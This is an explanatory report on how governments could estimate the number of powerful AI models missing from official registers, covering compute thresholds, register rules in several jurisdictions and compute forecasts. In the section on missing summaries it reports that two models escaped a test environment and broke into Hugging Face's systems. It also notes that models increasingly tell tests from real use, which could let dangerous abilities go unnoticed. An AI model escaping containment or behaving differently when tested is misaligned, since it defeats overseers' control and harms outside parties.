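# How Governments Could Estimate the Number of Powerful AI Models Outside Official Channels

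## What counts as a powerful model outside official channels?

Governments have begun to ask AI developers to report their most powerful models. A model is outside official channels if no government has received such a report about it, and nobody knows how many of these models exist. To estimate the number, officials have to rely on public databases, internet scans, chip sales records, satellite images or people inside the companies. They first have to decide what to count, because "model", "powerful" and even "how many" each have more than one reasonable meaning, and different meanings produce very different estimates.

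### Weights, training and compute

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Moonshot posted them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, though the files are far too large for an ordinary PC.

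The first stage of training is pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Later stages include fine-tuning, which adjusts the trained weights for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so many people can afford to modify a model that only a few companies could have trained. The modified version is called a derivative, and the original is its base model.

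Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts Falcon-180B's training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's, which implies roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a later Nvidia chip, about three times as good as the A100, so GPT-4's 25,000 chips come to about 8,300 H100-equivalents.

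A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP presents systemic risk, while the former US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. GPT-4's training compute falls between the two thresholds.

### The unit of counting

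In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. How many models that added to the world depends on the unit.

| Unit | Number for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Developer | 1 |
| Release | 1 |
| Training run | probably 2, leaving out trial runs |
| Released model | 2 |
| Derivative | at least 125 fine-tuned versions of the smaller model |
| Running copy | unknown; 7,394,917 downloads of the smaller model in one month of 2026 |

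The derivative figure comes from the Hugging Face entry for jxm's *gpt-oss-20b-base*, itself one of the 125. The download figure is on the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the smaller of the two models. Downloads are a poor measure of running copies and can be too high or too low. A server may download the same files each time it starts, while a person can download them once and copy them to any number of machines. *gpt-oss-20b* runs in 16 GB of memory, which a good home computer has, so many thousands of copies could be in use without any data centre.

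Which unit to count depends on the purpose. A regulator that enforces a compute threshold needs to count training runs. One that wants to send letters needs to count developers, and there are few of those at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, assumes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. Officials who want to know how far a dangerous model has spread need to count running copies.

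Counting derivatives, products and running copies as separate models inflates the total. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, hudabey (2026) offered a version converted to another file format, *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. DevQuasar's *moonshotai.Kimi-K3-GGUF* is the same model compressed to 2.9 bits per weight and labelled as fit only for testing. Neither derivative adds an ability that K3 lacked. When Rahman and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI searched for large models, they found chatbots on the market that had no model of their own and passed every question to OpenAI's. Running copies also cluster around a few base models. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study of internet-exposed servers that run the model-hosting program Ollama, found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers weighted the data.

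### Four populations

Models outside official channels fall into four groups, which leave different traces.

Undisclosed models are ones that a developer has trained and uses internally without announcing them. Nearly all the evidence of them is inside the company: test scores, internal documents, staff members' memories, and the chips the models run on. The public and policymakers know especially little about internally used systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Evidence therefore has to come from people with access, whether employees or invited outsiders. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Leaving such models out distorts estimates of AI progress as well as the count. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D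 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times when recent internal models were added to the data.

A public model that nobody has reported is much easier to find. Its maker may have had no duty to report it, or may have ignored one, but has still published an announcement, a paper or a download page. Officials can search for these models systematically and compare the results with the register. Epoch AI searched benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A search like this misses models whose makers never submit them for testing.

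Many derivatives of open weights are on model-sharing sites, where the page usually names the base model, as hudabey's does. A derivative kept on a private machine has no such page. It may become visible only if its owner connects it to the internet, where investigators could look for a model fingerprint, a pattern in its answers or weights that identifies its base model. Deleting the original does not help, because developers cannot recall weights after release.

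The fourth population consists of models trained in secret, where the developer hides the training and perhaps the building where it happens. There may be no such models. Large-scale training still needs chips, electricity, cooling equipment and skilled people, so governments can look for evidence in satellite images, power data, sales records and whistleblower reports. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of H100s equivalent to the one that trained GPT-4 would fall slightly below that threshold.

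An undisclosed model becomes public on the day its maker announces it, so every count needs a date. Models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, don't fit neatly into any of the groups. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable, and Digital Trends reported that the company had not publicly responded. Even if the accusation is right, K3 is not a derivative in the usual sense, because Moonshot would have trained it on Fable's answers without having Fable's weights, so a search for altered copies of those weights would miss it.

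### Which models are powerful?

Regulators have mostly defined powerful models by training compute, while companies have mostly defined them by what they can do. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compute has practical advantages because it can be measured with established methods, estimated before the model exists, and checked by outsiders with the firms that run the data centres. Compute also has an advantage for hidden models, because an investigator can estimate it from the chips used and the training time without access to the model.

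A compute threshold counts every large training run, even those that produce disappointing models, and misses strong models trained with less compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A threshold at that level, which the United States formerly used, would have missed most of a leading company's models that year. Extra compute during use can also make a finished model more capable, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold attaches a duty to it.

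The threshold for a powerful model can be fixed or can move as new models are released. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. As computing gets cheaper, more new models pass the fixed threshold every year. The moving threshold stays selective, but it can exclude a new model trained with as much compute as an older one that qualified.

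In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different shared yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the proposal at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan's reply, as IT之家 reports it, compares two of OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it also scores lower on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have applied to the weaker model first. This is because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, can greatly raise a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss.

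The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is benchmark results, which also identify efficient and distilled models that the threshold misses. But even a score that combines benchmarks is uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38, so it could fall on either side of a legal cut-off at 155. Government testers sometimes report how far a model lags behind the frontier instead. In May 2026, the US testing centre CAISI placed the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It would count as powerful only if the definition allowed a lag of that length.

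The choice of tests also changes which models qualify. K3 scored close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent British test of cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A count based on general benchmarks would include K3, but one focused on hacking might not. Few tests are still hard enough to establish what the most capable models cannot do, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes.

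A definition based on tests of dangerous capabilities comes closest to what worries officials. Developers choose abilities in advance, such as helping people make a biological weapon, and test for them. In one design described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), novices work through a simulation of an attack's core steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. This definition leaves out models that are strong only in harmless ways. It also leaves out every untested model, and trials with human volunteers are too slow to repeat for thousands of derivatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

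Officials looking for unreported models will usually have to start with compute as a rough filter, the role *Beyond Training* gives it, and then test any models they find. Compute can be estimated from outside evidence alone, while benchmarks require someone to put questions to the model and capability trials require days or weeks of access.

### Why governments want a number

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out the aim that governments know of every frontier training run within their borders and that somebody has assessed its risks. Officials cannot order an assessment of a model they don't know exists. An estimate of the number of models outside the register would show how incomplete the register is and roughly how many staff it would take to close the gap. It would be a bad measure of danger, because a thousand format conversions of one harmless model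 would raise the count by a thousand without adding any risk, while an undisclosed model with unusual abilities would raise it by only one. Models also differ in how much control their developers keep over them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide, which it could do because it held the weights. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

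### Counts, estimates and bounds

A count includes only models that someone has identified. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. If their compute figures are right, 81 is a lower bound on the number of such models at that date. They listed another 86 that might have passed that threshold but lacked confirmed details. The true number could exceed even the combined total of 167, because companies may have trained models without announcing them, and those models would be on neither list.

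An estimate is a calculated best guess, so it should include a range. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The real figure may fall outside this range if the assumptions are wrong.

An upper bound on the number of hidden models usually has to come from resources such as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Unidentified owners could therefore hold at most the remaining 4.5 million. This limit is loose because some of those chips belong to smaller companies that analysts already know, and it does not cover a known owner who trains a model in secret. Converting it into a maximum number of models also requires an assumption about how many chips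 one training run needs and for how long.

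## What do official registers record, and what do they miss?

No government keeps a complete list of powerful AI models. Several have partial lists, which cover different models because the filing rules differ. A developer may have to file because of the compute used to train a model or because the developer offers a chatbot to the public. Filing under the US federal scheme is voluntary. Officials do not publish most of the filings.

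| System | Trigger | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks | A list of models, required by law |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language | Technical documentation | Summary of training data |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Transparency reports, safety frameworks |
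| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 FLOP, large developers | Incident reports | Safety frameworks |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Results of risk management | No list of models |
| China, generative AI filing | Public service able to influence opinion | Security assessment | Names of approved services |
| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary early access | Nothing |

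### The EU's duty to notify

The EU comes closest to requiring a register of powerful models. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* gives two ways to classify a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model, the Act's category for the most capable ones. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also decide that a model is equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

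According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that plans a very large training run usually knows in advance that its model will meet the condition, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* says that the company must then notify the Commission before training starts. The Commission's files could therefore include models that don't exist yet, and some that the developer later abandons.

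When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the category if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, and the developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The number of notifications can therefore differ from the number of systemic-risk models. For example, ten notifications, one successful objection and two designations would give eleven systemic-risk models.

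Developers don't have to notify the Commission of less powerful models. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, could meet all these duties without notifying the Commission. Most derivatives add nothing to the Commission's files either, because under its guidelines a derivative counts as a new model only when the modification is large.

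Developers who publish a model's weights still have the main duties. They can be exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model presents systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A missing summary for an older model may therefore be legal.

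The threshold could also change, as the European Commission describes it as under review. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. If the threshold rises, developers will have to report fewer models even though no model has disappeared, so anyone comparing the register across years will need to correct for the change.

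### The list that Article 52(6) requires

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears on the Commission pages where a reader would expect it. The Commission's page with the text of Article 52 links to guidelines on who has to comply, but not to a list. The press release that opened enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announces a list of more than 180 organisations that have signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but does not mention a list of systemic-risk models.

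The Commission may well have an internal list, but without a published version, outsiders cannot tell how many models developers have notified or check whether a particular model is among them. The Commission does publish the names of companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. This list is a poor substitute for a register of models because it names companies rather than models, and signing is optional.

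### The United States

The US federal government had a compulsory reporting rule for less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

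Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, did not restore the duty. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. They were to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

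If the scheme works as written, officials will have a list of models that are strong at hacking and whose makers chose to take part. The list would leave out a model with low cyber scores even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders can't judge how complete the list is, because both the tests and the qualifying score may be secret. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to join or officials define covered models too narrowly. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* also points out that the access period applies only to models a company plans to release, which leaves out models kept for internal use.

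Officials narrowed the scheme further on 4 August, when they told leading AI companies at a closed White House meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the government's tests. This account comes from The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Hess (2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the exemption reportedly also covers American open-weight models, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

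Under the exemption, the government can still test these models once they are public, as CAISI had already done with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But officials would not learn about the next model like Kimi K3 until the day its developer published it, unless the developer chose to tell them shortly before.

State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries give California some information about unreleased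 models, but they need not list the models.

The compute threshold limits what California can learn through SB 53. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so Anthropic would not have to give the state transparency reports for them, even if one larger model brought the company under the law.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law, with the same compute threshold and a similar focus on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it has produced no filings. Neither state requires developers to register every model they train.

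### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree applies the strictest safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A Korean model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to present systemic risk if its developer offered it in the EU, but it would fall below Korea's threshold.

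Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to shape opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The requirement has no compute threshold. The administration publishes the names of the services it has accepted. It had announced 302 by the end of 2024 and has added many more since. Local offices separately register applications that use a model someone else has already filed, and had registered 105 by the same date.

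These totals are far larger than any plausible number of frontier models in China, because the lists count services. A small customer-service chatbot is one entry, as is a leading company's best model, and several entries can depend on the same base model. The lists also omit models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A researcher could use the lists to identify developers, but would still have to work out which model each service runs on and how much compute went into that model.

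### An outside check on the EU rules

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, so outsiders can check whether they comply. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searched for these summaries in August 2026, found 39 and evaluated 38 of them. The lab judged that another 20 models should have had a summary but did not, excluding models whose deadline falls in 2027.

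The researchers had to look for the summaries by hand. They expected simple searches to be enough, but they found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident, and OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act. Some of the 20 missing summaries may therefore exist somewhere the researchers did not look. The lab calls its analysis preliminary.

The 39 summaries and the 20 models without one aren't enough to calculate a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models. Google, for example, published single summaries for broad families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones within a family. If each summary covered one model, 39 of 59 models would comply, or about two-thirds. If each covered two on average, 78 of 98 would comply, or about 80%. Neither figure includes models that the researchers had never heard of.

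MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab could find, although the lab names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the Chinese companies that had recently released models, and also mentions Moonshot's Kimi K3. This suggests that the EU's public record is much weaker for Chinese models than for American and European ones. The missing summaries don't show that each of these companies broke the law, because the duty to publish one depends on whether and when a company put a particular model on the EU market.

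The existing summaries are often vague. Most earned about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named only one model and did not say whether the summary also covered its derivatives. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether the Luna summary was meant to cover both. This makes registered models hard to count even when every document is available.

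### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first requests for information later that month. The law firm article on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Commission's AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date fits better, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She published it on the weekend of 29 August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines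 d'entreprises* (2026).

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

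Other reports give "more than 30" as the total number of recipients of the information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48 says they included Chinese companies. The Commission has not published the names. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Brussels had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their models. The Commission was still reviewing replies that month.

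The figure of 30 roughly indicates how many developers the Commission knows about and has questions for. It is not a full count of developers, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some with which it was already in close contact. It is not a count of offenders either, since a request for information does not establish a breach. It also doesn't show how many models exist, because a company may have made one or twenty.

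Developers' replies could be more useful for counting models than the requests themselves. According to Mätzler, developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the AI Office must already have some idea of who they are. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

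The Commission has few people for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for all AI Office staff working on AI safety. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal models that no developer has reported.

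### A missing summary and a missing notification

The public can infer little from a missing training-data summary about whether officials know of the model. Developers must publish a summary for models starting at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, so some of the 20 models without summaries may never have needed a notification. The Commission may already have been notified of others. A developer could also publish a good summary for a very large model without notifying the Commission, and the Dublin researchers would have counted that model as compliant.

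Officials can know about a model even when no summary of it can be found. AIAL found none for GPT 5.6 Sol in August, but officials knew the model existed. OpenAI had confirmed in July that Sol was one of two models that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Stan reported. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with the company, according to Boursorama. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI had formally notified Sol as a systemic-risk model, but a published list under Article 52(6) would help to settle that.

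A missing summary is also much easier to detect than a missing notification, because anyone who knows that a model exists can look for its summary. For a notification, an investigator first has to establish that the model probably passed 10^25 FLOP or has high-impact capabilities, and then check the Commission's files. Researchers outside the Commission can do only the first step, by estimating training compute from what developers have disclosed.

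## How many models exceed a compute threshold?

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Depending on what the developer has disclosed, they may work from the model's size and training data, from the chips used to train it, or only from tests of the finished model.

### Estimating compute for one model

If a developer gives the number of parameters (another word for weights) and the amount of training data, the estimate is a single multiplication:

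training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to adjust the parameters, for a total of six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

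The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × top speed × utilisation

Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the same model. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so chips running at top speed throughout would have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of top speed they achieve is called utilisation. Rahman and colleagues assumed 30 to 50% when they estimated training costs, which gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama. Meta's own figure was about 40%, which gives 4.4 × 10^25, or 16% more than the first method.

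When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models it knew and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

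| Method for Llama 3.1 405B | Estimate, in 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 3.8 |
| Chips and time, 30 to 50% utilisation | 3.3 to 5.5 |
| Benchmark scores | 2.6 |
| Benchmark scores, all Llama 3 models left out of the curve | 4.6 |

All of these estimates put Llama between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Similar errors can change the count when a model is closer to a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the benchmark method gives 1.5 × 10^25, so an investigator who had only that estimate would have wrongly listed it as a systemic-risk model.

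The first formula can produce a much larger error if the investigator uses the wrong number of parameters. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The formula should include only those. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time, as its name indicates. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The correct estimate would be 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold, but using all 397 billion parameters would give 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

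### How Epoch AI searches

Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models. To find those above 10^25 FLOP, its researchers first reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They looked more briefly at other developers in the database. They then checked leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face for developers they might have missed.

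English-language news covers some countries poorly, so Rahman and colleagues also searched in 15 other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. In each language, they chose three to six AI keywords and read the first 100 results from the most popular search engine. The Chinese searches were among the most productive, and searching Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models the team had never heard of. Epoch later automated the news search. It covers five of the languages each month, so it should find a model within three months of its announcement in any of the 15.

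These searches find only publicly announced models. They can miss models behind commercial products, especially in cybersecurity, where a company may sell a service without revealing whether it has a large model of its own.

### The counts above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch's list contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. The newest date from mid-2025, so it leaves out every model released in 2026.

Epoch labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Llama 3.1 405B is a high-precision case. OpenAI's video generator Sora is a speculative one, and Epoch gives no compute figure for it. Epoch included Sora because it made better videos than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more chips than Movie Gen would have needed. Epoch also names 22 models that probably fall below the threshold but might not. The count could therefore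 range from nine to 55, depending on how many of the uncertain cases a reader includes.

The list may also count some training runs more than once. Epoch tries to leave out new versions of a model already listed, but it includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. IT之家 reports figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that put the pretraining loss at about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. One would expect losses this close if OpenAI had built all three on the same pre-trained model, but they don't prove that it did.

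Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, with high confidence. The other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below the threshold.

### Twelve models or more than thirty?

The consultancy blog Tech Jacks Solutions, in *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, reported in April 2026 that 12 models exceeded the EU's threshold, crediting Epoch for the count. Twelve days later, in early May, the blog's *Epoch AI May 2026* raised the figure to more than 30, again crediting Epoch. It suggested new releases or a change of method as the cause, but said it had no working link to the source. Later in May, the blog again gave a count of 12.

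New releases can't explain the jump, because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already gave a count of over 30 for June 2025, almost a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that somebody confused developers with models, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, also gives 12 as the number of organisations that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has confirmed the mistake, and a filter in Epoch's database could also have produced the 12.

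### Two forecasts

In their April 2025 GovAI forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They used Epoch's records of past models, projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, and divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on earlier years. They produced a range of scenarios by varying their assumptions about growth and how the compute would be divided.

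The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). The number of models crossing each threshold per year is also expected to rise every year. If the threshold instead moves with the frontier, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

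Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It estimates that run's compute from spending on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of training. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year, where "notable" means, for example, highly cited, widely used or the best at some task. Each model's compute is drawn at random from the historical pattern, in which a few models come close to the largest run and most use far less.

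The median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after the clusters already under construction, gives about 10. An aggressive one, in which investment booms and spreads across more developers, gives about 80. Versions with extra training on the same base aren't counted separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model.

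| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch's projection, start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| GovAI forecast, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch's projection, start of 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well about the end of 2028. If the number of models in Epoch's median projection grows by the same percentage each year from the start of 2027 to 2030, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

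The two forecasts differ much more about the present. If the number of models grew steadily from Kumar and Manning's starting figures to their ranges for 2028, there would be about 50 to 85 models above 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, and about 8 to 13 above 10^26. Epoch's median for the higher threshold a month later is more than twice as large. The most recent count, from mid-2025, is too old to tell which is closer. For Epoch's median to be right, developers would have had to announce about 28 more models above 10^26 FLOP in the year and a half after that count.

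### Kaplan's disclosure

Anthropic has since published evidence that favours the lower figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high, he wrote. The compute totals include reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

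One participant in that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, had published estimates and revised them the same day. He had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by inferring the models' probable size from the price of using them. He now thinks Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000, and trained the models with higher-precision arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed on those chips. Together these changes reduce his estimate by a factor of about four. Nesov also points out that "most" allows exceptions, and he expects that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

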